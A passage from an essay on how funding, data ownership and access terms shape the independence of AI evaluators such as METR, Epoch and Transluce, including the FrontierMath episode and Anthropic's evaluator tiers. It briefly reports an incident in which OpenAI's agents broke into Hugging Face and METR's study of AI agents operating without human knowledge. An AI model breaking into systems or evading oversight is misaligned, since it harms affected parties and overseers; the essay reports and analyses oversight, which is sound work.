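Announcements of new funding cause a similar problem. The 2025 commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* may pay for several years of work. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) describes one grant from that year, which provides $6.65 million over two years. Dividing a developer's payments for 2025 by $30 million would therefore probably give too low a share. This mistake could make an organisation seem to comply with a limit on revenue from one source, such as FAR.AI's 10% cap or the fee limits for financial auditors.

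A matching pledge normally pays out only as other people give. Longterm Wiki puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant to METR at $548,000, but $428,000 of that was a matching pledge and only $120,000 was an ordinary grant. METR's dependence on the fund in 2025 could therefore look more than four times as large in a calculation that includes the pledge as in one that leaves it out.

A sensible approach is to leave conditional promises out of the percentage until the recipient has met the conditions, but to list them separately, because a recipient still waiting for money has a clear reason not to upset the donor. That reason is weaker once an unconditional gift has arrived, since the donor can't easily take it back.

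One-off investment gains can also make the share misleading. If the invented evaluator made a $2 million profit selling investments, its revenue would rise to $12 million and the share from developers and their employees would fall from 35% to 29%, even though its relationship with them hadn't changed. It therefore helps to show these gains separately.

### Transluce: zero or 38 per cent

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, is unusual in publishing percentages. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025, 6% of its revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. No revenue came from AI developers themselves.

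Transluce's revenue share from interested funders is 0% if only companies count and 38% if their employees count too. Both figures are accurate, but if Transluce had published only the 0%, readers would have thought it much less dependent on interested funders. Transluce also reports the two companies separately, so someone reading its work on an Anthropic model can see that 32% of its revenue came from people who worked for Anthropic and 6% from people who worked for a competitor.

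Transluce treats an organisation as a developer if substantially the same people govern both, and names the OpenAI Foundation as an example, so a grant from that foundation would count as developer money. A "developer employee" is someone who worked for a developer at the time of the gift, so the 38% leaves out gifts from former employees who kept their shares. It also leaves out money from any foundation or private investor with a large stake in Anthropic, unless the shared-governance rule covers them.

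Free compute isn't in the percentages either. Transluce discloses it in the research outputs that use it, so a reader who wanted a yearly total would have to go through those outputs and would also need prices. Transluce has published the equivalent of the first two rows of the invented evaluator's table but not the last two, so its 38% could be close to the widest figure or well below it.

It would also help to know how many people gave the 32%. If forty Anthropic employees each gave a little, no one employee could do much harm by stopping. If one person gave nearly all of it, Transluce would have a major donor with a personal connection to a company it may evaluate.

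### Epoch AI: amounts without a total

Epoch AI publishes dollar amounts but no percentages, the reverse of Transluce. Its listed donations for 2026 add up to $26,718,096. Coefficient Giving supplied $26,072,096 of this, about 98%, in three grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied the rest.

That 98% is Coefficient's share of the listed donations. Its share of Epoch's revenue must be lower, because revenue also includes contracts, smaller gifts and any investment income. The contracts may bring in a good deal of money, since Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. Because the contract amounts aren't disclosed, outsiders can't calculate how much of Epoch's revenue comes from AI developers.

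If we ignore other income, developers would have had to pay Epoch about $3 million in 2026 to account for 10% of its revenue. Epoch lists three engagements with developers for that year, two with OpenAI and one with Google DeepMind. An average of $1 million each seems high for this kind of work, so the developers' share is probably below 10%, though this relies on a guess about prices.

Reaching the same 10% in 2025 would have taken only about $1.1 million, because listed donations that year came to $9.96 million. That total excludes a gift from Schmidt Sciences, which is listed without an amount. Epoch AI wrote in its 2025 impact report that it had raised over $10 million. If that refers to donations, the list includes nearly all of them, but it has no information about the contracts.

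Besides its $30,000 threshold for disclosing engagements, Epoch has a $70,000 threshold for donations. A single gift of $69,000 would be about a quarter of one per cent of the donations listed for 2026, so omitting it does no harm. But if forty employees of one developer gave $50,000 each, the list would omit $2 million. Any threshold that applies to each gift separately has this weakness, which an organisation can fix by adding up all the gifts from one developer's employees before applying the threshold. MATS avoids the problem by listing even very small gifts, including one of $400.

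### Grant size

A percentage doesn't show how much work the money pays for. Ten per cent of the invented evaluator's revenue is $1 million, which would pay for about two people for a year at the rate in AVERI's budget (about $460,000 per person). Ten per cent of a group with revenue of $300,000 is $30,000, which might cover part of one salary. If the smaller group lost that money, it could plausibly replace it with little fundraising effort.

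Ending Coefficient's October 2026 grant to Epoch would be an emergency for Epoch but only a minor budget change for Coefficient. The $22.7 million grant makes up 85% of the donations that Epoch lists for the year. Coefficient might spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of rough estimates from public information, which would make the grant a little over 2% of its spending in the field.

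In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas of work. *An update from Good Ventures* quotes the funder as saying that these areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Any group in those areas that relied mainly on Good Ventures lost far more than 5% of its own budget.

### Donor concentration

Two evaluators can each get 10% of their revenue from the same developer and still differ greatly in how concentrated their funding is. One might get the remaining 90% from a single foundation, while the second gets it in equal parts from nine funders. The usual way to measure this difference is to square each funder's share of revenue and add up the results. A total of 1 means that one funder provides all the revenue, and a total near zero means that many funders each provide a small share. The evaluator with one large foundation scores 0.82, and the evaluator with ten equal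 funders scores 0.10.

For the invented evaluator's cash revenue, the calculation is:

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.01 = 0.295

Dividing 1 by 0.295 gives about 3.4, so the evaluator's funding is roughly as concentrated as if it had three or four equal funders.

Economists call this sum the Hirschman–Herfindahl index and often use it to measure competition between companies. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, showed how much it depends on how one groups the money. They compared a charity with income streams of $1, $49 and $50 with one whose streams were $25, $25 and $50. The charities score 0.490 and 0.375, but both score 0.50 if an analyst merges the first two streams of each. When they tested the index on 103,701 American nonprofits, they found that merging streams often hid or weakened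 its relationship with financial health. Their streams were types of income, such as government grants or membership dues, so the study doesn't measure dependence on individual donors, although the index is calculated the same way.

Counting A's employees as one donor gives a score of 0.295. If 25 of them gave $100,000 each and decided independently, the score would be 0.235. If the foundation and the employees would all stop giving when A's share price collapsed, it makes more sense to count them as one source, which raises the score to 0.495. The right grouping depends on which donors would be likely to stop giving at the same time.

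For MATS's 2025 donations, the score rises from about 0.40 to 0.92 when Good Ventures and the two charities that passed on Coefficient's money are treated as one source instead of three separate donors.

A high score doesn't mean that anything is wrong. Bridgespan Group's *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* reports that most such nonprofits rely mainly on one category of funding, and it favours concentrating on one category over diversifying. The index also doesn't reflect who the funders are, so it is useful only alongside the revenue share. For example, an evaluator funded entirely by a government with no stake in AI companies would score 1, while one funded equally by ten AI developers would score 0.10.

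### Replaceability

How much a funder's departure would hurt depends on how long the organisation could manage without the money and who else might provide it, and the funder's share of revenue doesn't measure either.

Suppose the invented evaluator has $5 million in reserves that it can spend as it likes. It spends $10 million a year, so it could run for six months with no income at all. A more useful calculation divides the reserves by the monthly loss from one funder:

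- If the foundation stopped giving $4 million a year, the reserves would fill the gap for 15 months.
- If the foundation and A's employees stopped together, they would last about nine months.
- If B ended its contract, they would last five years.

A director who has 15 months to find another donor can probably risk annoying a foundation that provides 40% of revenue, but the same share would be much more worrying with only two months. Only money that the evaluator is free to spend should count as reserves. A multi-year grant paid in advance can make its bank balance look healthy even when it has already committed most of the money to particular projects.

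The *AI safety funder bulletin* suggests that there are now more funders besides Coefficient, which accounted for nearly three quarters of the 2025 giving it lists but only a little over half of the giving it forecasts for 2026. The 2026 forecast includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. The bulletin warns that some money may be counted twice, since funders also give to one another.

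Replacing a large organisation's main funder would be harder than it appears from these totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give about $30 million in total in 2026, and it would have to give nearly all of that to Epoch to replace Coefficient's funding there. Only a few funders could provide that much, and they may have other priorities.

Many of the alternatives also have ties to AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic, are among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a newer grantmaker. An evaluator that lost Coefficient's support might replace the money within a few months but end up with much the same conflicts of interest. If it accepted only money with no link to a developer, it would have far fewer options than a reader might expect from the bulletin's totals.

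Some kinds of support have only one possible supplier. If A stopped giving the invented evaluator free tokens for its public models, the evaluator could buy them, and raising the extra $1.5 million a year would be painful but possible. But only A can provide access to its unreleased models.

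## Looking for influence that revenue share does not show

A funder can shape research in six ways, whatever share of revenue it provides. It can choose the question, own the data, approve what the researchers publish, forbid them to name it, offer them jobs, or control their access to what they study. For example, a developer that stops sharing its unreleased models with an evaluator does not reduce the evaluator's revenue, but it may end the evaluator's most useful work. Most of these forms of influence leave a trace in a contract or a public record. Contracts are usually private, so readers may have to ask the organisation what it agreed to.

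### Six routes and where to find them

A company that commissions a study decides what the researchers look at. The scope of work, the part of a contract that sets out the task, shows how narrow the question is. In October 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters. However well SecureBio did that review, readers would learn nothing from it about the other chapters. It also helps to know who proposed the topic, since a developer can pick one where it expects to do well.

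Ownership affects who can check the work. If the funder owns a dataset, the researchers may be free to publish a paper about it but unable to show the data to a critic. The clause on intellectual property should specify who owns the material, and either that clause or a separate one should specify who can see it. For a benchmark, access matters more than ownership, because a company that has the answers can do better on the test even if it doesn't legally own them.

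Contracts can give funders several powers over publication, and the word "review" could refer to any of them. A right to comment lets the funder point out mistakes, a right to redact lets it remove certain kinds of information, and a right to approve lets it stop the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluators learned inside the company, this gives the developer nearly as much power as a right to approve.

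A funder can also forbid the recipient to mention the funder. The ban may appear in a "publicity" clause, or the contract's existence may itself be confidential. Such secrecy can be justified, because news that an evaluator is working with a developer may reveal that a new model is coming. METR (2026) sorts information about its funding, its relationships with developers, and the developers' models into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. Outsiders may get their first hint of a secret funder when a later version of a paper adds a name to the acknowledgements.

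In an access agreement, the clauses to check are those on how long access lasts and how it ends. An evaluator is in a weak position if the developer can cut off its access at any time, and in a weaker one if the evaluator can't tell the public that this has happened. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

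Influence through future jobs is the hardest kind to trace, because the prospect of a job can matter even if nobody offers one. Barnes wrote that METR hires people who might otherwise work for frontier developers and has to compete with those companies' rapidly rising pay. A researcher who may want to work at a developer in two years has a reason not to antagonize it now, though someone who has already turned down such a job for a lower salary may be harder to sway. This evidence is circumstantial, since it shows that researchers could move but not that the possibility has changed anyone's findings. The facts to look for are where former staff went, how soon they moved after assessing their new employer, and whether their contracts required them to wait. AEF-1 includes rules on access and employment.

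### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is the best-documented case in which the terms of a developer's funding mattered more than the amount. The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version. Epoch then approached several potential funders for the full benchmark and agreed terms with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. In return, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it commissioned and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a small set that Epoch would hold back.

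Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model the following month. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper therefore didn't mention OpenAI.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The same day, a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen most of the solutions, which anyone interpreting the 25% would have wanted to know.

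More than 60 mathematicians had written problems. Epoch had them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them to keep their problems out of email and online editing tools, so that the questions wouldn't leak. Many people took these precautions to mean that no AI company would see the questions. Epoch told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work, but not systematically, and it didn't name the company. It also didn't write to them about OpenAI on 20 December. Some might have refused to help had they known, particularly those who thought they were building a warning system for dangerous AI and didn't want to help a developer improve its models.

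In January 2025, after these facts began to circulate online, Epoch admitted it had made a mistake. Tamay Besiroglu, then a senior staff member, explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who paid or that OpenAI had access to much of the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as Epoch acknowledged, so it could have told all of them this from the start.

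Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems. The promise was only verbal, and several people urged Epoch to get it in writing. A written promise would have been easier to enforce but just as hard to check from outside. It might also have failed to cover the more likely problem, which is that a developer can use the benchmark to improve its models without training on it. With a private set of hard problems and their answers, the developer can test dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. Nothing public shows that OpenAI did this, or whether its promise covered it.

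The set that Epoch held back was supposed to allow an independent check. Besiroglu at first described it as though it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that it was still in development. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch then said it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

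Fifty problems are enough to detect that a model has memorised the rest of the benchmark, because its score on them would fall sharply, but they are too few to reveal a modest advantage. A model that can solve 25% of such problems will usually score between about 13% and 37% on a random set of 50, so a boost of five or ten percentage points would be hard to distinguish from luck. OpenAI would also have the questions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

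Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore practise on problems that its competitors couldn't see, even though the public scores appeared to compare all the companies on equal terms.

Even an exact figure for OpenAI's share of Epoch's revenue would not have told readers who had the benchmark's answers. The amount OpenAI paid isn't public, but one outside estimate, based on the pay in Epoch's job advertisements, put the cost of building the benchmark at between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch lists about $4.2 million in donations for 2024. If OpenAI covered the whole cost that year and Epoch had no income beyond that payment and the donations, OpenAI's share was between 9% and 32%.

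OpenAI later commissioned another set of even harder problems. For this and all later work, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its public list of funders now includes OpenAI. Epoch could not keep these promises under a contract like the first one, so it must either negotiate different terms or turn down clients who insist on secrecy. But the promises do not limit what a client can own, so a developer could still own Epoch's next benchmark and see the answers, as long as Epoch disclosed this.

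### Free tokens and other access

According to Barnes, developers give METR free model access so that it can evaluate their models, and several also provide it for research when METR isn't evaluating anything. METR says it also uses the free tokens for engineering.

Tokens that a company gives METR to evaluate the company's models are hard to regard as a payment. A company that opens its books to an auditor isn't doing the auditor a favour, since the audit can't happen otherwise. Tokens for METR's own research and engineering are much more like a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less work. METR doesn't publish separate figures for the two. Separate figures would be more informative than a single total, which would make METR look more dependent whenever it ran a larger evaluation.

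Access to unreleased models and internal records comes with conditions on what the evaluator can publish, and those conditions have changed a lot. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 under a non-disclosure agreement before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it never tested the released version. It later asked people not to call this work an audit.

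By the time of GPT-5, in August 2025, METR was publishing a full report, but OpenAI reviewed it first. Lucas Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He wrote that the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that a company review was reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. The list lets readers judge whether the missing material sounds important, though they have to take his word that it wasn't.

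In early 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the public report. But METR also made concessions, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes openly. Any company could have left without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR set itself a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

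METR also explained that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

This is the clearest evidence that a funder can have influence even when its revenue share is zero. The effect may have been small, since a careful author might cut a weak and marginal claim about anyone, and METR stands by its conclusions. The option to leave silently is more troubling because it can bias the whole set of results. If companies with something to hide tend to drop out, the rest will make the industry look safer than it is, even if METR describes each of them accurately.

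METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They told readers, as Reuters reported, that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about what to write and redact. They also stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

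The researchers were thinking about future investigations, including ones by other people at other companies. That motive was public-spirited, but it still led them to give more weight to OpenAI's preferences. A grant from OpenAI could hardly have given them a stronger incentive to do so.

### The October negotiations and Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. But two anonymous sources told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were privately asking for strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks had softened.

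Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

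The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since someone who spends months inside one developer and then moves to a competitor could do real damage without meaning to. But two of the safeguards under discussion would weaken evaluators' independence. The first would have company employees watch the evaluators as they work, which would make it harder for staff to speak openly. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with their employees. The second would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A small evaluator under that rule might depend on a single company for all its inside access, and would have no alternative if the relationship broke down.

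Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators own no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. The company is developing three levels of access, which Reuters described as follows:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
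| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly dispute the redactions |
| Third | Similar to that of an Anthropic employee | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier and METR is the only evaluator in the third. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

A favourable report from the first tier should carry less weight than the same report from the third, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review, so it will already know what SecureBio found when it decides on the promotion. Anthropic says it approves new evaluators' reports because they need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship. A newcomer might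 well misread a result, but Anthropic could give evaluators that time by moving them up after a fixed period, or by letting someone else decide when they are ready.

METR's rights in the third tier are much stronger. Anthropic's redactions there must fall into "narrow, predefined" categories, according to the company post quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and METR can dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

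Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison omits that bank examiners work for a regulator and that the bank can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep METR on. METR also works with several other developers, so it isn't operationally dependent on Anthropic overall, but its embedded team can work at Anthropic only as long as the company agrees.

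### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR faced the hardest test of its independence so far on 5 November 2026, when it published two reports on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR titled the longer one *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and the other reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at the time, and Amodei had recently called for AI developers to slow down.

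METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power Anthropic used in training, and surveys of staff, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

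The terms were less generous than those of the third tier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and nearly everything METR had come to see was non-public. METR could publish its overall conclusions, describe its access, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's account that it submitted a full report of about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

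Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons are plausible, but they would usually justify removing the same material, so outsiders can't tell how much of it Anthropic would have released if safety had been the only concern.

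METR still criticised Anthropic. It had read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. METR added that the redactions had limited how detailed its estimates could be. Anthropic's control over the evidence thus made it harder for METR to show the public how large the understatement was.

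This is good evidence that Anthropic couldn't dictate METR's conclusions, but the test was easier than it looks. Rapid progress isn't clearly bad news for a company about to sell shares, even if it is awkward for a chief executive who has called for a slowdown. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. An assessment that found serious safety failures, or showed that Anthropic's models were falling behind, would have been a harder test.

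An earlier review contained less that investors would like. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic later gave METR deeper access, so the criticism doesn't seem to have hurt METR. METR published both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed.

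METR's researchers also seem to have changed their minds because of what they saw. According to thezvi, the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If they had just repeated their existing beliefs, they would have published a lower number. But the evidence came through Anthropic, which withheld a few items entirely. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR collected data, did analysis and commented on the results. METR considered them the best-informed people on the subject, which is a good reason to use them, but their involvement also means that the company helped to frame the evidence.

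Readers can therefore reasonably believe that METR reached its own conclusions, but they can't check whether those conclusions are right. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, as Infobae reported, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence. Other experts might have read such ambiguous evidence differently. METR's lack of cash from Anthropic doesn't help readers check its conclusions, and a large cash payment wouldn't have made checking them much harder.

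### Clauses that matter more than a high percentage

Readers who know about a large unrestricted gift from a developer can allow for it by reading the report with more suspicion and looking for other evidence. Some contract terms make this difficult or impossible, even when little or no money changes hands. The ranking below starts with the terms that readers are least able to correct for.

1. **The funder can block publication, or withdraw from a study without anyone saying so.** Readers see only the results that the funder was willing to release. They can't adjust for missing reports if they don't know that any are missing.
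2. **The recipient can't name the funder or describe the terms.** This can hide every other clause on the list. It ranks second because readers can at least examine the work itself, and because such secrets sometimes come out, as OpenAI's role in FrontierMath did.
3. **The funder can redact any non-public information.** For an evaluator inside a company, that may cover nearly all the evidence. The clause is much less worrying if the contract defines the categories in advance and lets the evaluator say what kind of material is missing and whether it mattered. A right to publish "non-confidential" findings, such as FAR.AI insists on, is only as strong as the definition of "confidential".
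4. **A company that will take the test owns it or can see the answers.** This can distort every comparison with its competitors. A set of problems that the company has never seen can limit the damage, if it is large enough.
5. **The developer can end access at any time without giving a reason.** The evaluator then has to consider, with each criticism, whether it will be able to do the next assessment. This is worse if the contract also stops it from working with other developers. It comes last because evaluators can resist the pressure, and METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that they sometimes do.

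## What studies show about funding and findings

That ranking rests on reasoning and a handful of cases. To learn whether funding changes findings in general, researchers need many similar studies that differ in who paid for them. Medicine has thousands, and the sponsored ones favour the sponsor more often than the others do. Accounting researchers have measured how heavily auditors depend on particular clients, with more reassuring results. In AI research, there are several counts of who takes industry money but very little evidence on how it affects findings.

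### Drug and device trials

To study how funding relates to findings, researchers usually collect trials of similar treatments, group them by who paid, and count how many in each group favoured the treatment. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that this works in medicine because most trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues reviewed 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials, for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence.

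Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports its results as risk ratios. Each ratio is the percentage of industry-sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the percentage of other studies with that outcome.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
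| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, about 64% of the manufacturer's studies would too. That is a good reason to discount a sponsored result somewhat, but not to ignore it. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to support any conclusion.

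On the standard checks of methods, sponsored studies were about as good as others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and keeping track of them, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed the difference in findings. Part of that difference may come from how the studies were written up, because the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers).

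The review's search ended in 2015. The review shows how often sponsored studies report favourable results but not how much they exaggerate a product's benefits, because the 19 papers on that question reported their data too differently to combine.

The gap varies a lot between fields and methods. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a 2007 analysis of nutrition research by Lenard Lesser and colleagues. It found that studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as studies with no industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. But *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* reports only 3.2% more positive findings in industry-funded nutrition studies. The two analyses seem to have counted different things, and neither number would be a sensible discount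 to apply to AI evaluations.

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, later the senior author of the Cochrane review, investigated why review articles on passive smoking reached different conclusions. Reviewers draw on the same published studies, so running different experiments can't explain their disagreements. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) cites Barnes and Bero's paper among the evidence that research with industry ties leans towards the outcomes the industry prefers. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

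### Why the gap doesn't prove that money changed the result

In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Bero said the Cochrane review provided "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. The review's comparison can't support a claim that strong. Funding wasn't assigned at random, so sponsored and independent studies may have differed in other ways from the start.

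The most innocent explanation is that companies fund trials of products they expect to work. A manufacturer has usually seen early test results before it pays for a large trial, so its trials could succeed more often than other people's even if every researcher was impartial.

A company can also choose an easy test. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview that found most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products, or a different dose of the same drug. The results may be accurate, but they don't show doctors whether a competitor's drug is better.

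Funders can also influence findings by choosing which researchers to support. Suppose ten scientists honestly disagree about whether a product is harmful, and the manufacturer funds only the three who think it is safe. Those three publish more, train more students and get promoted, so their view becomes more common in the literature, though nobody has changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". It would make sponsored research look biased even if no sponsor ever pressured a scientist.

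Companies may also leave bad results unpublished. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists this among the likely causes of the gap, along with choices about study design. Each of these choices can be hard to criticise on its own. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. A collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter method. It found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less (p = 0.015), but treated this as not significant after correcting for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.076). Correcting for many tests is good practice, but if a company is strict about harms and lenient about benefits, its product will look better than it is.

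Following the same people over time would help distinguish between some of these explanations. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. If their conclusions changed after the move, selection alone could not easily explain the change, although people may join a company because their views are already changing.

A funder's choice of evaluators can bias the published evidence on a product as much as pressure on them can, although pressure matters a great deal to someone reading a single report. If a developer hires only evaluators it expects to be lenient, the published reports will be too favourable on average, even if each evaluator gets just 1% of its revenue from that developer.

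### Which questions researchers study

Funders can mislead the public without affecting any result, by paying for research on one question and neglecting another. *The 'snowball effect'* cites a 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues for the conclusion that industry funding can move whole fields towards topics that suit commercial interests. In a separate study, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and only 10% at highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, so those projects could all be sound and still draw attention away from the sponsors' products.

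Documents from lawsuits show that the tobacco industry deliberately used research funding to steer attention away from the harms of smoking. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts that the industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 of having spent over $130 million on independent research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge of the funding, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or that nicotine was addictive.

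Social media research shows a similar pattern, but nobody has comparable documents to explain it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. They found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. They didn't compare the findings of articles with and without ties on the same topic, and they couldn't tell whether the companies had changed anyone's interests or had supported people who already studied users' behaviour.

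The study had to rely on public records, which miss a lot of funding. The CVs of academics who had edited the articles showed that public data captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics. This is a problem for any study that compares "funded" with "independent" research, because if many of the supposedly independent papers have hidden funding, the two groups will look more alike than they are.

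*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies of industry's influence on academic research found a shift towards private interests, while others found no significant shift. Many of these studies relied on interviews or surveys, and researchers may not notice what has shaped their choice of topic.

### Auditors and their largest clients

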